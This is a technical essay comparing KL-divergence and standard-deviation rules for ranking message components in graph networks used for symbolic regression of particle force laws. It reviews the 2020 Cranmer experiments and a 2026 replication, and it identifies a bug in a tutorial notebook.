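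Cranmer and colleagues minimize the absolute error instead of the squared error. Let a be the change in the prediction when the component changes by 1. If the prediction is otherwise perfect, noise raises the average loss by about 0.8aσ, which is proportional to σ rather than σ². When the noise is small, the best σ is about 1.25β/a. This differs from the formula for squared error, but components with more effect on the prediction still get less noise.

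The second assumption is that training has converged. An untrained edge model usually outputs numbers close to zero, which correspond to means near 0 and variances near 1, so every component starts out almost idle. A useful component can get stuck in this state, because training doesn't push the node model to give weight to a component that is pure noise, or the edge model to put information into a component that has no weight.

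A common way around this is to start with a β of 0 and raise it gradually. Alemi and colleagues (2017) needed to do this to get any information into the hidden numbers of their most powerful models of handwritten characters. Their paper also includes a small artificial example in which the right amount of information is 0.5 nats. Standard training matched the data perfectly with an average divergence of only 0.0002 nats, because the second network could produce the right outputs without the hidden number. When they trained for a divergence of 0.5 nats instead, they got 0.4999 and recovered the true structure.

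A node model has less room for such shortcuts, because it gets the neighbours' positions only from the messages. But it gets the receiving particle's own position, velocity, charge and mass directly, so the KL penalty tends to remove these from the messages wherever the node model can supply them itself. A low score for a quantity means only that the message doesn't carry it; the prediction may still depend on it.

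The third assumption is that β is suitable. To see why this matters, suppose each component carries one normally distributed quantity, the second network multiplies it by a constant and adds the result to the prediction, and the loss is half the squared error. Let V be the variance that this quantity contributes to the correct output. If V is greater than β, the best noise variance is β/V and the score is ½ ln(V/β). If V is less than β, sending the quantity would increase the weighted KL penalty by more than it would reduce the prediction loss, so the component stays unused.

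Two components with V equal to 4 and 1 score 3.00 and 2.30 nats at β = 0.01. At β = 0.5, they score 1.04 and 0.35 nats, so their order and the gap of 0.69 nats are unchanged. At β = 2, the first scores 0.35 nats and the second drops to 0, even though the correct output still depends on it. A researcher who saw only the last ranking would wrongly conclude that the system needs only one component.

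If β is very small, the KL penalty is too weak to push unused components back to the prior in a reasonable training time, so some may keep small noise and a high score even though the model doesn't use them.

Whether a given β is large or small depends on the units of the prediction. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) extends Kumar and Poole's formula and shows that β has the same effect as the error variance that the model assumes for its output. Recording the accelerations in units ten times as large would make every absolute error ten times smaller, so the same β would have ten times as much weight relative to the error. A β of 1 is therefore a much heavier penalty for springs than for the 1/r² force, whose accelerations vary far more.

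### Adding up noisy messages

The derivation above assumes that each component goes straight to the node model. In the graph network, the node model receives only the sum of the incoming messages, which is noisier than a single message. The variances of independent noise add, so three messages with σ = 0.1 give a sum whose noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17. For an idle component, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1.73 with three neighbours and 2.65 with seven. If a spring network uses two components, the node model has to learn to ignore the other 98 noisy inputs.

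The means also add up, but if two neighbours pull a particle equally hard in opposite directions, their means cancel while the noise from both remains.

Changing one message by δ changes the sum by δ, so each message has the same sensitivity s as the sum. If the loss simply added up the prediction errors of all particles and the KL charges of all edges, the best noise for each message would still be β/(β + s), whatever the number of neighbours. But Cranmer and colleagues average the prediction error over particles and the KL divergence over edges. Four particles have twelve edges, so the charge on one edge counts only a third as much, relative to the error of one particle, as it would in a plain sum. With eight particles and 56 edges, it counts a seventh as much. For n neighbours, the best noise variance of each message becomes

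σ² = β / (β + ns).

More neighbours therefore mean less noise in each message. If s is 9β, the variance per message is 0.036 with three neighbours and 0.016 with seven, but the variance of the sum is almost the same, at 0.107 and 0.109. Averaging alone makes every component that the node model uses score higher in the larger system. This doesn't affect the order of components within one network, but scores from systems of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

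The same averaging lets us estimate how much accuracy is lost when β = 1. If one component carries one part of the force, such as the horizontal part, its noise causes an average absolute error e in the matching part of the acceleration, and e is proportional to σ. When σ is small, the KL penalty on the n incoming messages adds up to −β ln σ plus terms that hardly depend on σ, because each message's penalty is weighted by 1/n. The sum e − β ln σ is smallest when e = β. With β = 1, noise alone should therefore cause an average error of about 1 in each part of the acceleration. If the loss adds the parts together, the total should be about 2 in two dimensions and 3 in three.

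The measured errors are of this size. On springs, networks trained with the KL penalty had test errors of 1.7 in two dimensions and 3.8 in three, compared with 0.047 and 0.11 for networks without a penalty. Much of the extra error probably comes from the size of the penalty rather than a failure to learn the forces. By the same estimate, a β of 0.01 would reduce the error from noise in two dimensions to about 0.02. At β = 1, however, sending a part of the force that changes the accelerations by much less than 1 would increase the penalty more than it reduced the prediction error. KL ranking would therefore place a component that carries this part among the idle ones, even though the true law depends on it.

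## When the two rankings agree and when they differ

Researchers rarely compute both rankings for the same network, but they can if the network was trained with the KL penalty. Ranking components by how much their means vary from edge to edge can give the exact reverse of ranking them by average KL divergence.

### Spread relative to noise

Suppose the mean of a component varies over edges with variance v around an average of 0, and the network adds noise with variance σ². If the means follow a normal distribution, so do the values that the network sends, and their variance is v + σ². Someone who knows the edge still can't predict the noise, so a variance of σ² remains. The uncertainty of a normal variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Knowing the edge therefore reduces the uncertainty by

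½ ln(v + σ²) − ½ ln σ² = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²).

This is the mutual information between the edge and the component, and it depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio v/σ². A component with a large spread carries little information if its noise is just as large. *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning* (2025) uses the same formula for many variables at once, and relies on mutual information staying the same under rescaling. For example, multiplying a component by 10 multiplies both v and σ² by 100, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

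If the means don't follow a normal distribution, as with the copy of the sending particle's charge, the formula gives only an upper limit.

*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) measures how clean a network's latent values are with a similar ratio, the average squared mean divided by the average noise variance, on a logarithmic scale. But the squared mean includes any constant offset, which carries no information, so v is safer for ranking components.

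### Three components under both rules

The table shows the results of both rules for three components whose means follow normal distributions centred on 0. The last column is the KL divergence minus the information. This difference equals the mismatch between the component's overall distribution and the prior.

| Component | v | σ² | Standard deviation of the mean | KL (nats) | Information (nats) | Mismatch (nats) |
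|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.30 | 3.05 | 2.31 | 0.74 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Standard-deviation ranking orders them C, A, B. KL ranking orders them B, A, C.

Component C ranks first by standard deviation because its mean varies most, but it carries much less information than A because its noise variance is 100 times A's. A and B carry almost the same amount of information because B is nearly a copy of A at 30% of the size, with the noise reduced in the same proportion.

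B's higher KL divergence comes from this smaller size. Over all edges, B's values have a variance of 0.0909, compared with 1 for the prior. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V has a KL divergence of ½(V − ln V − 1) nats from the prior, which is 0.74 nats for B. The KL penalty counts this narrowness as if it were information. C's variance of 5 is larger than the prior's, which adds 1.20 nats to its KL divergence.

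In this table, KL divergence ranks the features by how much information they carry, but it doesn't always. If C's standard deviation rose from 2 to 2.5, its KL divergence would be 3.13 nats and it would rank first under both rules. It would still carry only 0.99 nats of information, less than half as much as A or B.

### When the orders match

Let m be the average of a component's mean over all edges. The average KL divergence is then

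½(m² + v + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

If two components have the same noise and m is 0 for both, they can differ only in v, so both rules put the one with the larger v first. The components also need equal sensitivity for this order to match what the model uses. Fixing a component at its average raises the loss by about ½sv, where s is the sensitivity, so a component with a large v can still have little effect if s is small.

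The two rankings can easily differ when features differ in their noise or average. A constant mean of 2 adds 2 nats to the KL divergence but nothing to the standard deviation. When the standard deviation of the noise is already small, halving it adds as much to the KL divergence as raising v by about 1.4.

The orders also match in a network that has fully converged under the KL penalty, because training should have brought v + σ² to 1 for every component with an average of 0. Training to convergence would change B and C. Shrinking C until its total variance is 1, and enlarging the node model's weights to compensate, would cut C's KL divergence from 2.00 to 0.80 nats without changing any prediction.

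After this adjustment, v equals 1 − σ², so the component with the least noise also has the mean that varies most. Each component's score is then ln(1/σ). *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) gives this as an approximation for many trained autoencoders, with a total of d ln(1/σ) for d hidden numbers. The approximation works for A, but for B it gives 3.51 nats, well above both the KL divergence and the information.

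A researcher ranking components of such a network by standard deviation has to compute the standard deviations from the means. The values the network sends include the noise, so their variance is 1 for every component, used or idle.

In *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained variational autoencoders on a simulated flow past two flat plates. Two hidden numbers are enough to describe this flow, but the researchers provided ten and computed the standard deviation and KL divergence of each. With β at 0.001, every hidden number had a KL divergence near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. An unused number can have a standard deviation near 1 only if the calculation includes the noise. The top numbers in this network differed between the two rules, but none of the ten was useful.

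With β at 0.0001, latent features 4 and 9 had standard deviations slightly above the rest, and changing either one clearly altered the reconstructed flow. Feature 10 had the lowest standard deviation but the second-highest KL divergence. Varying it across the range it had taken on the validation data hardly changed the output.

The top two by KL divergence therefore included number 10 in place of at least one of the two useful numbers, while the top two by standard deviation were correct. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that a large KL divergence is not a clear indicator on its own. A nearly constant value sent with little noise would produce this pattern, because its divergence would come mostly from mismatch with the prior. However, the success of the standard deviation was fairly lucky, since full convergence would have removed the small differences it relied on.

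### Active units

Research on variational autoencoders has its own variance rule, given in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015). The paper calls a latent feature an active unit if its mean, which leaves out the noise, has a variance above 0.01 across the data. In a standard variational autoencoder with 50 latent features, the paper reports 19 active units for handwritten digits and 28 for handwritten characters from many alphabets.

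The threshold could have been quite different without changing these counts much, because the variances fell into two widely separated groups. The researchers also removed the inactive units from every model they had trained, and the test log-likelihood changed by less than 0.06 nats each time.

The rule works well here because the KL penalty fixes the scale. In a converged network, a mean with a variance of 0.01 carries only about 0.005 nats. The same threshold would fail on a network trained with the L1 penalty. In the dark matter network, the component that led to the new formula had a standard deviation of about 0.01, so its variance was about 0.0001, and the rule would have classified all 100 components as inactive.

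The variance of the mean is also better for counting components than for ranking them. In a converged network it can't exceed 1, so all heavily used components have similar variances. A component with noise σ = 0.1 has a variance of 0.990 and a KL score of 2.30 nats, while one with σ = 0.03 has a variance of 0.999 and a KL score of 3.51 nats. The variances still put the two in the correct order, but a small estimation error could easily reverse it.

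KL divergence can also be used to count active hidden numbers. In *Balanced Neural ODEs*, Aka, Brunnemann and colleagues (2024) trained a variational autoencoder with 512 hidden numbers on data from a simulated thermal network with 14 varying parameters. With the hidden numbers sorted by average KL divergence, the average dropped from above 1 nat for the fifth to almost 0 for the sixth. They count a hidden number as active if its average exceeds 0.1 nats. In a converged network, this threshold corresponds to a variance of about 0.18, so it is much stricter than that of Burda and colleagues. With a gap this wide, though, the two criteria should usually give similar counts.

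Some researchers instead report each latent feature's share of the total variance. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) found that each of 20 latent features accounted for between 3% and 9% of the variance of the means, and took this as a sign that the network used all of them. Shares alone can't establish this, because if all 20 means had shrunk to a variance of about 0.0001, each would still have a share of around 5%. Ruling this out requires the variances themselves.

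The number of active units also depends on how the network was trained. Burda and colleagues continued training their autoencoder, which had 19 active units, with an objective that estimates the likelihood more closely by using 50 random draws per image. The count rose to 22. A network trained with that objective from the start had 25 active units, and further training with the standard objective reduced this to 23. The images were the same throughout, so the number of active units is not simply the number of quantities in the data.

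### Water-filling

Information theory gives a way to decide how much information each component should carry. Suppose a sender describes several independent, normally distributed quantities to a receiver. *Rate Distortion Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) derives how to divide a limited amount of information among them to minimize the total squared error. The sender chooses a common error level λ. A quantity with variance V greater than λ gets ½ ln(V/λ) nats, which reduces its error to λ. A quantity with a smaller variance gets none, and the receiver guesses its average.

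This method is called reverse water-filling because you can picture each variance as the height of a bar standing in water of depth λ. Only the bars that rise above the surface get any information.

For example, if three quantities have variances of 9, 4 and 0.25 and the level is 1, the first gets 1.10 nats, the second gets 0.69 and the third gets none. Their errors are 1, 1 and 0.25. As the available information increases, the level falls, and the third quantity starts to receive information when the level drops below 0.25. In this problem, ranking by variance gives the right order.

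That depends on every error being equally harmful. If an error in one quantity affects the prediction more than the same error in another, we have to multiply each squared error by a sensitivity s. The solution has the same form, with sV in place of V:

| Variance V | Sensitivity s | sV | Nats by variance alone | Nats with sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
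| 0.25 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 1.10 |

The order is now reversed. The quantity that varies most gets no information, and the one that varies least gets the most.

A network trained with the KL penalty and a squared-error loss solves a problem of this kind, with β as the water level. Its best score for a quantity is ½ ln(V/β), where V is the variance that the quantity contributes to the correct output, so the score includes the sensitivity. Standard-deviation ranking doesn't include the sensitivity unless training ties the size of a component to its use.

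In *ARD-VAE*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) include the sensitivity directly in the ranking. They give each hidden number in their variational autoencoder a normal prior and keep re-estimating its variance from the encoded data. Such a prior removes the mismatch in the earlier table, so the KL divergences of A, B and C would equal their information, at 2.30, 2.31 and 0.80 nats. But because the prior adapts to each hidden number's scale, the penalty no longer fixes that scale. Saha and colleagues found that idle hidden numbers kept low but nonzero variances, which made it hard to choose a threshold.

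One method multiplies each latent feature's variance by the average squared change in the output per unit change in that feature, which cancels the effect of scale. It then keeps the features that account for 99% of the sum of these products.

Researchers tested two sets of artificial images, each with six known underlying factors by their count. Starting with ten latent features, they kept an average of 5.8 on one set and 6.4 on the other over five training runs. On handwritten digits, they kept about 12 or 13, whether they started with 16, 32 or 64. This stability is encouraging because the result should depend on the data, not on how many spare features the researcher provides. However, the calculation also needs the second half of the network.

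### Principal components and prediction

Water-filling also explains when it is right to rank correlated quantities by variance. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the data varies most, and so on. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* describes the standard compression method, which removes the correlations by switching to these directions and then applies water-filling to their variances. For normally distributed data and squared error, no other method can reproduce the data more accurately with the same amount of information.

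This would be a strong argument for ranking by variance if the node model had to reproduce the messages, but the model uses them to predict accelerations, and variance can be a poor guide to what predicts an outcome. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to the common practice of replacing a regression's inputs with their principal components and dropping those with small variances. Some textbook authors had defended the practice by saying that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe gave four examples in which the low-variance components helped predict the outcome.

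The clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. Two of the measurements are the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. They tend to rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. But the difference measures humidity, which affects the height of the clouds.

Jolliffe tested this on air temperature, dew point and sea-surface temperature data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973. The last principal component was approximately the difference between air temperature and dew point. It accounted for only 0.4% of the total variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

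The other examples came from published work. In a chemical engineering problem with nine inputs, six components were important, including one with 0.06% of the variance. In a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, the component with the least variance out of ten was the third most important. In an economic example, components with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance both belonged in the regression.

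Small components don't always matter. In the two best-known earlier examples, the original analyses found that only large components were important, and Jolliffe suggests that this helped spread the misconception that small components never matter. He recommended checking how each component relates to the outcome.

The analogy with messages is limited because the L1 and KL penalties reduce variation that the node model doesn't use, while nothing reduces the variance of weather measurements that don't help to predict cloud heights. In a network trained with either penalty, the argument is mainly a reason not to discard a component just because it is smaller than the others.

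### The bottleneck for normal variables

The information bottleneck takes the outcome into account from the start. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives the exact solution when the input x and the outcome y are jointly normal. The best summary consists of certain directions in x, each with some noise added. Here λ now stands for the fraction of a direction's variance that y leaves unexplained. It is 1 for a direction unrelated to y and 0 for one that y determines completely.

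The directions enter the summary in order of λ, starting with the smallest. They use the original convention, in which a larger β means less compression. A direction enters when β exceeds 1/(1 − λ), and it then carries

½ ln[(β − 1)(1 − λ)/λ] nats.

This formula doesn't include the direction's variance. Measuring an input in different units changes its variance and can change the principal components, but it doesn't change λ. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly, uses the same directions.

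Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, with variances of 100 and 1. The outcome has two parts, y₁, which is x₁ plus noise with variance 300, and y₂, which is x₂ plus noise with variance 0.25. Principal component analysis ranks x₁ first because it has 99% of the variance. But y₁ leaves 75% of the variance of x₁ unexplained, while y₂ leaves only 20% of the variance of x₂ unexplained. The bottleneck therefore encodes x₂ first, when β exceeds 1.25, and x₁ only when β exceeds 4. At β = 10, it encodes 1.79 nats about x₂ and 0.55 about x₁.

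KL ranking doesn't necessarily reproduce this order, because the prediction loss depends on the units of the outcome. With half the squared error as the loss and a KL weight of 0.5, x₁ would score 2.65 nats and x₂ would score 0.35, because x₁ contributes a variance of 100 to the outcome and x₂ contributes 1. The large noise in y₁ doesn't affect the scores, since no message could reduce the error it causes.

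Dividing each part of the outcome by the standard deviation of its noise changes the contributions to 1/3 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, which restores the order Chechik and colleagues found. This adjustment is unnecessary for springs because the horizontal and vertical accelerations have the same units and, by symmetry, the same statistics. It matters when a network predicts different kinds of quantities, such as a temperature and a pressure, because a change of units alone could then reverse the KL ranking.

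## What the force-law experiments found

Cranmer and colleagues used these rules on particle simulations with known forces in 2020, and Tan and colleagues repeated some of the experiments in 2026. In both studies, symbolic regression recovered more force formulas from networks trained with the L1 penalty than from networks trained with the KL penalty. However, neither study compared the two rules on the same network, so the results don't show that standard-deviation ranking is better.

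### The 2020 simulations

The original study covers six force laws in two and three dimensions, with 4 or 8 particles. Here m₁ and q₁ are the mass and charge of the receiving particle, and m₂ and q₂ are those of the sending particle.

- **Spring:** the force is 2|r − 1|, as described earlier.
- **Damped spring:** a spring with added drag.
- **1/r:** particles attract each other with a force of m₁m₂/r.
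- **1/r²:** particles attract each other with a force of m₁m₂/r².
- **Charge:** the force is q₁q₂/r², so equal charges repel and opposite charges attract.
- **Discontinuous:** there is no force below a distance of 2, and particles attract each other beyond it.

Cranmer and colleagues trained networks in four ways for each law:

- **Unpenalized:** messages have 100 components, and no penalty applies to them.
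- **Right-sized:** messages have exactly as many components as the simulation has dimensions.
- **L1:** messages have 100 components, and the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.01.
- **KL:** messages have 100 noisy components, and β is 1.

A right-sized network needs no ranking because there is no choice of features to make. The researchers used standard-deviation ranking for the unpenalized and L1 networks and KL ranking for the KL networks.

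### Fit to the true forces

The researchers fitted each of the top two components in two dimensions, or the top three in three dimensions, to a linear combination of the true force's parts. They measured the fit by R², the share of a component's variance that the combination explains, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. "Yes" in the table means that symbolic regression also recovered the force law from the top component.

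| Force | Unpenalized | Right-sized | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, 2D | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
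| Charge, 2D | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |

The comparison between the unpenalized and L1 networks is the cleanest because they use the same ranking rule and differ only in training. On 2D springs, adding the L1 penalty raised R² from 0.032 to 1.000. The unpenalized network still predicted almost as well, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.045 for the L1 network. Its messages must have carried the forces, since the node model has no other information about the neighbours. R² was therefore low because the two message components with the largest standard deviations didn't look like forces, even though the network had learned them.

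The L1 network had the same problem with charges. In three dimensions it had the lowest error of the four networks, at 0.94, but its top components had an R² of only 0.002. The right-sized network had a slightly higher error of 0.99 and an R² of 0.980. The L1 network almost certainly encoded the force in its messages too. The published results don't show whether the ranking missed the components that carried it or no single component looked like a force.

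For the KL networks, R² fell sharply between two and three dimensions on every law except charge, where it rose from 0.185 to 0.425. Cranmer and colleagues don't explain the drop.

R² also depends on what counts as the true force. From the right-sized network on the 2D 1/r law, the search recovered

(4.59 m₂Δy − 15.5 m₂Δx) / r²,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical displacements. The receiving particle's mass, m₁, is missing. The message is therefore the force divided by m₁, which is the acceleration that the neighbour causes. If the researchers had compared this message with the full force, the variation in m₁ would have limited R² to about 0.37. Since they report 1.000, they presumably left m₁ out of the comparison as well.

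Tan and colleagues explain why m₁ can disappear. The edge model can compute forces and leave the division by mass to the node model, or it can compute accelerations itself, and the predictions are the same either way. A network that sent perfect spring accelerations would have an R² of only about 0.37 when compared with spring forces, so a low R² doesn't always mean a message is uninformative.

### The recovered formulas

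The formula for the top component of the L1 network on 2D springs is

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The second factor is zero at the rest length of 1 and changes sign there, as a spring force should. The first factor shows that the component mixes the horizontal and vertical parts of the force. For the discontinuous force in two dimensions, the search on an L1 network found a formula that switches on at exactly r = 2.

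The failures look quite different. From an unpenalized network on the 3D 1/r law, the search returned

(0.041 + m₂ × s) / r,

where s is 0.021 if the displacement along the third axis is positive and 0.067 otherwise. This has roughly the right dependence on distance, but it jumps between two values instead of changing smoothly with direction.

The study is inconsistent about the KL network on 3D springs. The network is listed as a success in the table of recovered laws but as a failed example in the text, with the formula 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz. This formula resembles a spring force at large distances but doesn't change sign at the rest length. Only about 8% of pairs in three dimensions start closer together than the rest length, compared with 22% in two dimensions, so the 3D data provide less evidence of the sign change for a search to use.

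The two results come from different search programs. Cranmer and colleagues used Eureqa for the formulas in the text and PySR for the table, because PySR let them give every law the same settings and amount of search. They report that, given enough time, the two programs produced equivalent results for formulas this simple. The disagreement could come from the search time or from chance, so this success is less certain than the others.

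Successful recovery also doesn't require a high R². The search succeeded on the KL network for 3D 1/r, where R² was 0.332, but failed on the KL network for 2D 1/r², where R² was 0.770. One reason may be that the search uses only the top component, while the fit uses the top two or three. The paper doesn't specify how it combines the fits for these components into one R². If it averages them, one component that fits perfectly and two that don't fit at all would give 0.333.

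The rule for choosing a formula can also select one that omits part of the force. For the right-sized network on the 2D 1/r² law, the search listed −142m₂Δy/r³, with an error of 160, and a longer formula that also includes Δx, with an error of 18. The rule scores each formula by the drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of complexity, which gives the shorter formula 0.435 and the longer one 0.417. It therefore selects the shorter formula, although that formula's error is almost nine times as large.

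Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network to predict the total energy of the particles. This network computes one energy for each pair, so there is again nothing to rank. For charges, the search found a pair energy of 0.0019q₁q₂/r plus terms that don't affect the motion. This has the correct form, so the search can handle a law as complicated as the charge law. The L1 network's failure on charges probably comes from its messages or from the choice of components.

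### Prediction errors

The next table gives the average absolute error of the predicted accelerations on new simulations.

| Force | Unpenalized | Right-sized | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, 2D | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |
| Damped spring, 2D | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Damped spring, 3D | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Discontinuous, 2D | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
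| Discontinuous, 3D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| 1/r², 2D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/r², 3D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Charge, 2D | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Charge, 3D | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |

The L1 network had the lowest error or tied for the lowest in nine of the twelve cases. The KL network had the highest error in all twelve, between 1.2 and 69 times that of the unpenalized network. A KL network's components may therefore match the true force poorly because the network learned the force poorly, which no ranking rule can fix.

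### The 2026 replication

Tan and colleagues repeated the spring, 1/r, 1/r² and charge experiments with four particles in two dimensions. They kept every fifth time step and trained on 700,000 snapshots. Their edge and node models have three hidden layers instead of two. They also added a fifth kind of network, the pruned one described earlier.

The paper's test errors are below. The last column is the standard deviation of the true accelerations, which is the square root of the reported variance.

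| Force | Unpenalized | Right-sized | L1 | KL | Pruned | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 7.29 | 0.23 | 7.5 |
| 1/r | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 15.40 | 0.28 | 9.4 |
| 1/r² | 24.07 | 25.25 | 21.67 | 57.80 | 23.77 | 314 |
| Charge | 18.20 | 19.12 | 18.06 | 39.80 | 19.40 | 238 |

The KL network again did worst on every law. On 1/r it may not have learned anything useful. Always predicting the average acceleration would give an average absolute error of at most 9.4 in each direction. If the network's reported error of 15.40 is an average over the two directions, the network did worse than this constant guess. If it is the sum, the constant guess would have an error of at most 18.7, so the network did modestly better at best.

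The other four networks had similar errors, except on springs, where the right-sized network did clearly better. The L1 network had the lowest error on 1/r² and charge, but not on springs or 1/r.

Tan and colleagues took two components from each network and searched for a formula for each one. The next table shows which formulas had the correct form. "One direction" means the formula includes only Δx or only Δy.

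| Force | Unpenalized | Right-sized | L1 | KL | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | both, but only Δy | both | both, one in one direction | both, Δx in one and Δy in the other | both |
| 1/r | second only | both | both | neither | both, one with an extra constant |
| 1/r² | first only, one direction | both | first only, one direction | both, Δx in one and Δy in the other | both |
| Charge | neither | both, Δx in one and Δy in the other | second only, one direction | neither | both, one in one direction |

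The right-sized and pruned networks gave the correct form for all eight components, the L1 networks for six, and the unpenalized and KL networks for four each. Although the last two have equal counts, their results on springs differ in an important way. The KL network's two formulas together describe the whole force, while both of the unpenalized network's formulas describe the vertical part. The unpenalized network's second component largely duplicates its first, so the horizontal part is missing.

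The labels are also fairly generous. One formula that Tan and colleagues count as correct, from the pruned network on charges, is

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033) / ((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086.

One formula lacks Δy and contains three small constants that are not in the true law. The formula for the first component of the L1 network on 1/r² is m₂(Δx + Δy + 0.435)/r³, which includes both directions, although the results table lists only one.

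Using a KL network, Cranmer and colleagues (2020) recovered the 2D 1/r law but not the 1/r² law, while Tan and colleagues recovered 1/r² but not 1/r. Neither paper reports results from repeated training runs, so the difference could come from chance variation between networks or from the changes in the setup. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about a ranking rule.

### The tutorial's selection code

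SymTorch's tutorial *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs* provides a notebook for repeating the experiment. Its code for KL networks correctly computes the average KL divergence of every component and finds the positions of the top two. It then mistakenly passes the symbolic regression function the message values at those positions instead of the positions themselves.

For example, suppose components 17 and 42 rank highest, counting from 0. The edge model's outputs alternate between means and log-variances, so the notebook should pass 34 to the first search and 84 to the second, the positions of these components' means. Instead, for the first search it doubles the values of both means on the first edge. If those values are 0.8 and −1.3, it passes the pair 1.6 and −2.6. For the second search it does the same with the second edge. These numbers don't identify any output, so the search would most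 likely stop with an error.

Doubling the positions instead of the values fixes the mistake. The notebook's saved run uses a network of the right size, so it never reaches this code. The mistake is in the tutorial and is not evidence that the paper's KL results are wrong.

The saved run also shows how a search can miss a law that it has already found. To save time, the notebook trains the network for only 30 passes through the data and runs 200 search iterations instead of 7,000. For the second component on springs, the final list includes

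−1.463(Δy − 0.689Δx)(1/r − 0.996),

which is the spring law almost exactly, with an error of 0.066. But the program selected a longer formula that contains log r and the receiving particle's mass, because it fitted the component better, with an error of 0.028. The component was fine, and someone reading only the selected formula would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't learned the spring law.

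### Why the KL networks may have predicted badly

Neither study tests why the KL networks had such large errors. The explanations below are inferences from the published numbers.

The size of β probably accounts for much of the error in the 2020 study. By the earlier estimate, noise at β = 1 should add about 2 to the error in two dimensions and 3 in three. In two dimensions, the KL penalty raised the error by 1.2 to 1.7 over the unpenalized networks for the three spring-like forces. In three dimensions, it raised the error by 2.9 to 4.0 for every law except 1/r². These increases are close to the estimate, but the two-dimensional increases of 7.7 for 1/r² and 11 for charge are much larger.

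Noise in the test predictions can't be the main problem in the replication. Cranmer and colleagues draw new random messages every time they run a KL network, including during testing. Tan and colleagues test with the message means, which removes the noise, but their KL networks still had 30 times the error of the unpenalized network on springs and 59 times on 1/r. Noise during training could still have increased the error, because a node model that learns from noisy messages may respond too weakly to them and would keep doing so after the noise is removed.

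The effective β in the replication is unclear. The paper's formula for the KL penalty has the same divisor as its L1 formula. Taken literally, that divisor makes the effective β 0.01 instead of 1. Even with β at 1, the estimated error from noise would be about 2, far below 7.29 and 15.40, so something else was probably wrong with these networks. They may have got stuck early in training with most components idle. Neither paper mentions raising β gradually to prevent this.

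The KL penalty may also lead the network to understate the very largest forces, because it includes half the square of each mean. In the 2D 1/r² simulations, two particles of mass 1 at a distance of 0.01 attract each other with a force of 2,500, because the simulation adds 0.01 to the distance. At the starting positions, the standard deviation of the horizontal force is about 150 with the simulated range of masses, compared with about 20 if every particle has a mass of 1. If a component carries this force scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the close pair needs a mean of up to 17, which adds about 140 nats to the penalty on that edge. If both particles had a mass of 3, the force would be nine times as large and the penalty would be about 11,000 nats. At the same scale, the L1 penalty would rise only from about 0.17 to 1.5.

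This could explain the unusually large increases in error for 2D 1/r² and charge, but not the R² of 0.214 on 3D springs, where the forces are always much smaller.

### Separating the rule from the training

The table below shows which combinations of training and ranking the studies tested. It leaves out the right-sized and pruned networks because they have no spare components to rank after training.

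| Training | Standard-deviation ranking | KL ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | both studies | neither study |
| L1 penalty | both studies | neither study |
| KL penalty | neither study | both studies |

The L1 and KL results differ in both the training and the ranking rule. The penalties also differ in strength, and researchers in neither study tried to match them. A crossed design would test the missing combinations of training and rule, so that researchers could change the rule while keeping the network the same.

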